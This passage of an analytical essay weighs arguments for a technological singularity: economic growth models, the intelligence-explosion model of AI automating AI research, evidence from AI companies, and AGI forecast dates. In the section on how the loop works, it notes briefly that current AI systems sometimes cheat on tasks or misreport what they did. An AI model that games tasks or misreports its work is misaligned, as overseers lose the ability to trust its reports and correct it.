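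Critics of Kurzweil's historical evidence usually object that he chose the milestones. His charts run from early life to the computer and plot the time between events against how long ago they happened. Recent inventions are much better documented than ancient ones, and their importance is easier to see, so almost any list will be crowded near its end. Because he measures back from the present, the gaps also tend to shrink toward whatever year the chart is drawn. A scholar in 1700 could have charted farming, writing, printing, the telescope and the pendulum clock and found history speeding up toward 1700. Computer prices are much better evidence of acceleration, but they cover about a century and a single industry.

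Robin Hanson uses world output, which avoids having to choose individual inventions. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) is the source of Sandberg's three growth periods. Output grew at a steady rate within each period, so it never becomes infinite in Hanson's model either. He looks for a date in the jumps in growth rate between periods. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubled every nine to sixteen days. He thought the pattern weakly suggested such a change within about a century.

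"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern consists of only two jumps. Nobody measured output in the hunting period, so Hanson's figures for it depend on guesses about how many people were alive. His model fits the recent slowdown better than a hyperbola does, since growth within a period settles at a steady rate in his model. However, the model gives very little indication of when the current period will end.

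David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to measure the uncertainty that the earlier curves left out. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from an equation that allows hyperbolic growth and adds random shocks, so a given level of world output leads to a range of possible growth rates. He fitted the equation to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE and calculated when output would become infinite, starting from its level in 2019. Output eventually becomes infinite in nearly all the possible paths, with a median date of 2047. A later version of the paper, Roodman (2026), has the same median.

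Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each figure in the series. Most of them fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range, but only about a fifth would have if the model described the randomness correctly. The series is therefore smoother than the model implies. One possible reason is that scholars fill the gaps in ancient data with smooth estimates, in which case the series contains less information than its length suggests.

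Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output for that period closely follow estimates of population. Hanson and Roodman therefore rely partly on the same kind of evidence as von Foerster. Agreement between a date based on population and one based on output is weaker support than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

The slowdown since about 1960 is a more serious objection. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds that world output now grows roughly exponentially and rose about 40 percent from 2000 to 2014, or about 2.4 percent a year. A smooth hyperbola with k = 1 and an infinity in 2047 would require growth of nearly 5 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in 2037. The random shocks in Roodman's model allow growth to lag and then catch up, so one slow decade doesn't refute it, but he acknowledges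 that his model has difficulty reproducing the stable growth of recent decades.

In his defense, he points out that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. He also doesn't take the infinity literally. If the model includes natural resources that people can use up, growth no longer reaches infinity, and an explosion can end in a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and that the range of plausible futures is wide. This conclusion is more reliable than the 2047 date because it doesn't depend on exactly where the curve ends.

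### Whether AI could restore the feedback

Defenders of the method can explain the slowdown. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the singularity in von Foerster's equation depended on a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. The loop broke when people stopped using extra wealth to have more children. AI might restore it, because money could then buy researchers directly.

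In Yakovenko's two equations, if population stops growing, the growth of knowledge and technology becomes ordinary exponential growth. This is roughly what happened in the richest countries, where income per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson attributes the long acceleration before this to the fact that, for most of the past 10,000 years, labor, capital and technology could all increase as output increased. He attributes the recent steady growth to the fall in fertility, after which labor no longer increased with output. If AI systems could do the work of people, labor would again grow with output.

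AI workers could also multiply much faster than people. Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic population growth had to stop when its time scale approached the length of a human life. That limit would not apply to AI systems, because companies can copy them.

Demographers disagree about whether the feedback loop ever existed. Spears says von Foerster misunderstood what causes population growth, and that falling child mortality could raise it only once. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, agrees about mortality but thinks the close fit may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and so survived better. The two explanations can be combined, because discoveries such as germ theory helped reduce child mortality. But the population data alone cannot show how much faster a larger population makes discoveries,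 and the case for an AI-driven singularity depends on that number.

Even if the loop was real, AI would have to replace people in nearly all the work that produces new technology to bring about a singularity. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast and then stop accelerating. A tenfold speedup would change the world a great deal, but it would fall far short of a singularity.

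The AI workforce would also have to grow at an increasing rate. Copying software costs little, but every copy needs chips and electricity, and people have to build the factories and power plants until machines can. If the supply of chips grew by a steady 40 percent a year, technology could grow faster than exponentially, as in Kurzweil's second formula, but it would not reach infinity at any date. It could do that only if better technology kept shortening the time the supply of AI workers takes to double, and if new ideas did not become harder to find fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra workers.

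Evidence for this would have to come from AI research, chip production and the economy, since ancient population estimates don't bear on it. A useful sign would be growth rates that rise with the number of AI workers, both inside and outside the AI industry. World output has recently grown by only around 3 percent a year, so it doesn't show this yet. That is weak evidence against the reply, because AI systems have only just begun to do research and the effect would appear in laboratories first.

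Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the date. Roodman's median of 2047 depends on how fast output grew when nearly all workers were human. If AI takes over their work, the acceleration starts when AI can do that work, which could be before or after 2047, and its pace depends on machines that didn't exist for almost all of the period he studied. A forecaster who believes in the loop therefore still has to estimate when AI will be able to do research and how much that research will speed up progress.

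## Why AI research done by AI could bring it early

AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding up AI progress only if they added research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that they might. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would do much of the automating. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress so strong that years of advances arrive within months or less, which does not require growth to become infinite.

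Arguments that AI research done by AI could bring the singularity early focus on software. Better chips also improve AI, but a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems start doing the work of researchers at AI companies, who write code, run experiments on computers, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete only research tasks that take an expert seconds, but now they can complete some that take hours or days. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it happens mainly on computers, many results have clear scores, and the companies know their own work well. Current systems still need human help. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did,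 and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

This research then has to produce better AI, by reducing the computing power needed to train or run a model of a given ability or by raising the ability itself. AI can also produce training data for its successors, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its basic design. Similarly, a language model can spend extra time on a problem, and developers can train the next model on the best answers.

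The largest change comes from running many copies of an AI system. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be wrong. Many copies would also duplicate one another's work, and a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

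Better software then enlarges this workforce again, because the same chips can run more copies. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Older technologies also speed up their own development. Engineers use computers to design better chips, but people still do most of the work, so a faster chip speeds up only part of the process. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

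### When each improvement speeds up the next

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured, for example, by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the equation for hyperbolic growth from the previous section, with λ − β in place of k. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

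The ratio λ/β, usually written r, gives the returns to research. If r is above 1, the added effort outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and that β is 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The doublings take 4 months, 3.5 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them together fit into about 31 months. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows:

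| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 1 month |
| 1.0 | 1 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 81 months | 16 months |

Even in the slow case, software improves a thousandfold in less than seven years. If r is below 1, software alone cannot cause an explosion, but it could still bring a great deal of change.

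Chan and colleagues' calculation is more dramatic. They take λ as 1.40, β as 1.01 and the first doubling as 4.5 months, which is roughly how fast software improvements now double the efficiency of training. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. The formula gives an infinite rate about two months later, so it must break down soon after the point they use it to predict. They acknowledge that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chips can run only so fast. Economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

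### Estimates of the returns

The values of λ and β come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. However, the 90 percent ranges are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values well below 1.

The estimates could also be wrong for reasons that the ranges don't reflect. AI companies were adding chips quickly throughout the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress they credit to software may have depended on the extra computing power. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figure. On the other hand, most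 estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so r could be higher. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which is a rough guide to how much work people did.

An r above 1 is plausible given these estimates, but it isn't safe to assume, because the model holds computing power fixed while the data come from a period when it was rising.

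In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined the uncertainty about r with three other unknowns: how much the first fully automated researchers would speed up progress, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. To illustrate large gains, they cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold improvement might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

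Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. The limits of software are especially uncertain. In an online reply about *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that their range for these limits was much too narrow and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Their percentages are best read as a summary of two informed people's opinions.

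### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers and bought no more chips, each AI would have a thousandth of the computing power each human had.

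How much this matters depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues accept that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion. But researchers already use very small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do this, though a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well additional researchers can make up for scarce computing power and got inconclusive results.

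Some improvements also help only when a company has enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which a model's ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

The need for chips to run experiments is probably the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion from software alone, because it would apply even if AI researchers were as good as the best human ones. In practice, companies keep buying chips, and the world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Experiments can therefore grow too, but only as fast as the supply of chips.

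### Tasks that resist automation

If people still did even a tenth of the research, the speedup could not exceed tenfold, as in the previous section's example. The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Training then takes 50.5 units instead of 100, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven help to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Some software also has little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the maximum possible efficiency, researchers can at most double it.

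Chan and colleagues reply with a theoretical result showing that an explosion is possible if AI takes over research on both software and hardware fast enough, even though some tasks are hard to automate. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow progress, so such tasks could still prevent an explosion in practice.

One of these tasks may be judging whether an AI system has become more intelligent. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and coding partly because a computer can check many of the answers. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody has an equally fast test for general intelligence, especially above the human level. AI can help write and grade such tests, but people would still need a way to check the grades. Without reliable tests, the loop might stall, or it might produce systems that get better only at the tests.

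Data raises a similar problem, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from successful attempts. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, feedback may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

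Human staff can take part in AI self-improvement without stopping it. In Burtsev (2026), *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the strength of this loop depends on the share of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next system. If a better model could raise research productivity by 20 percent, but reviewers have time to check and use only half of its results, the real gain is about 10 percent. Burtsev divides the real gain by the productivity lost as new ideas become harder to find. When the ratio is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A company whose staff review results quickly could therefore have a stronger loop than one whose AI works alone but often produces unusable results.

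### Retraining time

A company that finds a better training method gets the full benefit only after it has trained another model, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" to mean the time each cycle of the loop takes. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite improvement, so growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements become. Solomonoff's example reached its "infinity point" after four years only because each generation took half as long as the one before.

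Ord doubts that the generation time can shrink toward zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. A better training method takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He describes a plausible explosion in which growth would speed up while AI took over from human researchers, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off as the systems approached some limit.

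Burtsev finds a similar speed limit. If each development cycle takes six months and multiplies a company's small initial advantage by 1.5, that advantage could double no faster than about every ten months, even with unlimited numbers of AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around the delay. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training instead of starting again, and more efficient algorithms can shorten the training itself. Nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

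Retraining time is a good objection to infinite growth, but a weaker one to premise 1. If a company trained a model every three months and doubled the quality of its software each time, the software would improve 16-fold in a year. At today's doubling time of 4.5 months, it would improve a little more than sixfold. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in Kurzweil's second formula. For example, if the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, A grows as an exponential of an exponential. For people trying to keep up, it would matter little that such growth never reaches infinity.

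### Diminishing returns and Thorstad's critique

Research tends to become harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses considerations of this kind to argue against the singularity. He argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and other philosophers who defend it haven't overcome the reasons for doubt. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

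Chan and colleagues' equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. Human researchers can't multiply every time they make a discovery, so in most fields the rising difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the help from earlier discoveries. AI researchers could multiply, but whether this would be enough to offset the difficulty depends on the size of r, which philosophy can't settle. Still, Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence from anyone who expects accelerating growth to continue for a long time. Chan and colleagues themselves say that r must eventually fall below 1, because software and hardware have limits.

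Premise 1 doesn't require the acceleration to last very long. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, when software is about 360 times as good as at the start. Between 2019 and 2026, human researchers reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. An explosion could therefore make progress ten times as fast with a smaller improvement than people made in those seven years.

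This comparison means that the existence of some final limit is a poor reason to dismiss the premise. A critic would need evidence that the limit is close, or that r falls below 1 well before software reaches it. The comparison doesn't prove that another 360-fold improvement is available, because the easiest ideas may be gone and companies were adding chips during those seven years.

### Evidence from inside the companies

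Most of the available figures measure how much research work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also has an index of how much research work its AI model, Claude, "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. The index rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

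Neither figure measures the speed of progress. If AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or smaller, if AI mainly leads the easier projects.

Surveys come closer to measuring speed. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff reported about four times. People judge their own productivity badly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. There is some more direct evidence that AI is getting better at choosing research directions. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's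 2025 models. But Naam's doubts about how well benchmark results carry over to real work still apply, because choosing a good next step is only part of completing a project.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Then they multiply three quantities:

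- how much additional research effort improves algorithms;
- how much better algorithms raise the index;
- how much each additional point on the index adds to research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

The estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, and therefore that tripling the effort triples the efficiency. Tripling the efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each point increased research effort by about 15 percent, because seven points would nearly triple the effort, which would improve the algorithms by about as much again.

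To estimate how much each point actually contributed, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is right, each of those points added about 9 percent. If the true gain was only twofold, each added a little over 4 percent. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

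This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on uncertain estimates. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because the published estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort only tripled, the threshold falls to a little over 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself on the staff's own estimate. That combination is unlikely, partly because research effort has probably grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and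 AI labor.

The pace of progress isn't enough to determine whether a company's loop of AI improving AI has passed the threshold at which it sustains itself. Burtsev shows that a company with many chips and researchers can progress quickly even if its loop is weak, and that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices a speedup. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, which is consistent with a loop on either side of the threshold. Companies also learn from one another's published methods and hire one another's staff. Improvements that spread this way can make the industry's combined loop self-sustaining even if no single company's is.

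Premise 1 does not require a self-sustaining loop, however. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stopped growing, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. For this, AI would have to take over nearly all the work and have enough computing power for the experiments, but r would not have to be above 1. A large speedup is therefore more likely than a self-sustaining explosion, and the available evidence supports it better.

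Cunningham and colleagues also think that a speedup is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms and solving mathematical problems, than for the broad abilities that most of the economy uses. In that case, AI research could advance quickly while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check, such as teaching or managing people.

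## The forecast dates and how such forecasts have fared

Premise 2 is that AI will greatly speed up AI research within years. Published dates for advanced AI run from 2027 to 2098. Much of this spread arises because forecasters were answering different questions, though people often compare the dates as if the question were the same.

### What each forecast dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability exists once one AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use the capability in common products or routine work. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030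 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Premise 2 concerns only AI's ability to take over AI research, which it might gain before it could do most other work. The forecasts that match this premise best are for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. They come from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland.

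Other groups forecast when AI will reach broader capabilities. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when an AI system will meet a fixed set of tests for general ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) about AGI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date in its latest survey was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

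Several people published new forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave the Hinton Lectures in November. He expects AI to start automating AI research, and capabilities to improve much faster, within a year or two. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes his view as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, though his own phrase, quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, was a "reasonable chance". Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029.

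Two co-founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis now puts it two to three years away. Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia.

Few people give dates for the later stages, but Kurzweil does. He gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for people merging with machines, which would transform society. He repeated both dates in a 2024 book.

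| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | None stated | Judgment from hardware trends |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | None stated | Projected computing power |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | People merge with machines | 2045 | None stated | Projected computing power |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | None stated | Time-horizon trend and judgment |
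| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Time-horizon trend and judgment |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated | Judgment |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated | Judgment |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | Judgment |
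| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows development | Judgment |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated | Judgment |
| Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | None stated | Judgment |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | None stated | Combined predictions of users |
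| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Survey of a standing panel |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2042 | No major disruption to science | Survey of published researchers |

The forecasters who revised their dates that autumn mostly moved them earlier. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years as recently as December 2025, though Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *AI #194*, Zvi attributes many of the changes to METR's report on the speed of AI research. He thinks people have now moved their dates too far, partly because they had moved them too little before.

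Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more convincing because surveys, prediction websites and models of computing power all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, since forecasters read the same benchmark results and listen to one another. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, used to expect AI much smarter than people in about ten years. Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron* reports that he came to think it might happen far sooner after hearing in Christiano's lectures that it could take 18 months. Treating the two men's views as independent evidence for an early date would count Christiano's reasons twice.

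### From sixteen hours to a working month

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the system succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the system tasks of known length and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the model a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to reach it is

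log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, which is close to several recent estimates, it will reach a working month in about 14 months, in May 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, the average that Sarma and colleagues cite for 2019 to 2025, it will take about 24 months, until March 2028. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in July 2028 at the faster rate and in April 2030 at the slower one.

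The forecast dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours instead of 16, each date would come only one doubling time earlier.

METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its current tasks take people that long. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon lies at or beyond the longest ones, so METR must infer it mostly from the shape of the curve. One or two extra successes can then change the estimate a great deal.

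As a result, nobody could check the extrapolation with these tasks. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and one with a horizon of 167 hours would both succeed at almost all of them. To tell the two apart, METR would need many tasks that take weeks, and would have to pay skilled people to do them or estimate how long they take in another way.

Because the horizon is defined at a 50 percent success rate, an AI system with a horizon of one working month would still fail half of all month-long tasks. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, the whole project would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. But if a company could easily recognize a good result, it could run one task five times and get at least one success about 97 percent of the time, assuming the attempts failed independently. This might work for software with automatic tests, but it would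 work much less well for a legal strategy or a school curriculum, where judging the result can take as long as producing it.

A stricter success rate gives later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the 80 percent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026. It would have to double 5.8 times to reach a working month, which would happen by March 2028 if it doubles every 4 months and by about September 2029 if it doubles every 7. Even at 80 percent, a project that needs five such tasks in a row to succeed would fail about two times out of three.

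METR's tasks are mostly in software and related research, and a computer can score many of them. Much of AI research is similar work, so the tasks are more relevant to premise 2 than to AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. On the faster trend, AI would reach the multiweek threshold in 2027, if a 50 percent success rate is enough. The extrapolation therefore makes premise 2 plausible for this decade, provided the trend continues and results on METR's tasks carry over to real projects, which Naam disputes.

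### Why the medians lie decades apart

Small differences in wording can move a median by decades. AI Impacts found a median of 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a median of 2098 for the automation of all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain an earlier gap of this kind by noting that full automation also requires deployment. But according to Portfolio, the question was when occupations could be automated, which concerns capability rather than deployment. AI Impacts says the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear, though differences in definition and framing may contribute.

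Forecasts can also use the same name for different events. Sarma and colleagues quote one definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts uses. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel sets a high bar for AGI, which Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. Lee also asks how anyone will be able to grade the prediction of "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, since the report doesn't define the term.

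In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI fairly broadly as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed. The institute's panel, which used a stricter definition, places AGI in the middle of the century.

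Some of the dates also depend on conditions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute puts its panel's median probability of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100, so it implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would reach 50 percent some years later. Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year similarly assumes that nobody slows development. His overall probability must be lower if he thinks a slowdown has any real chance of happening and working.

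Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust current trends. Sarma and colleagues describe one group that expects more computing power, with modest improvements in methods, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. A second group thinks the field needs new ideas. Its more optimistic members expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and its skeptics expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, belongs to the second group because he thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan.

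A forecaster can believe a breakthrough is necessary and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 percent of researchers said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 percent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These shares add up to about 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of the researchers must have held both views. Similarly, Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029 but lists learning from experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems.

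Forecasts based on trends can shift as much as those based on opinion. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match a human brain and when a developer could afford to use that much in training. Her median date was about 2050. Later analyses with newer data on hardware spending and algorithms gave central estimates around 2030. The method's assumptions are easy to inspect, but Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude and that modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the date by decades.

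Medians can also make two people seem further apart than they are. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But for the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029, Erdil gave a probability of about 20 percent and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. Patel reports that neither considered this a huge difference, and that both thought society needed a plan in either case. Erdil's 20 percent might be enough to justify a government preparing for such an event.

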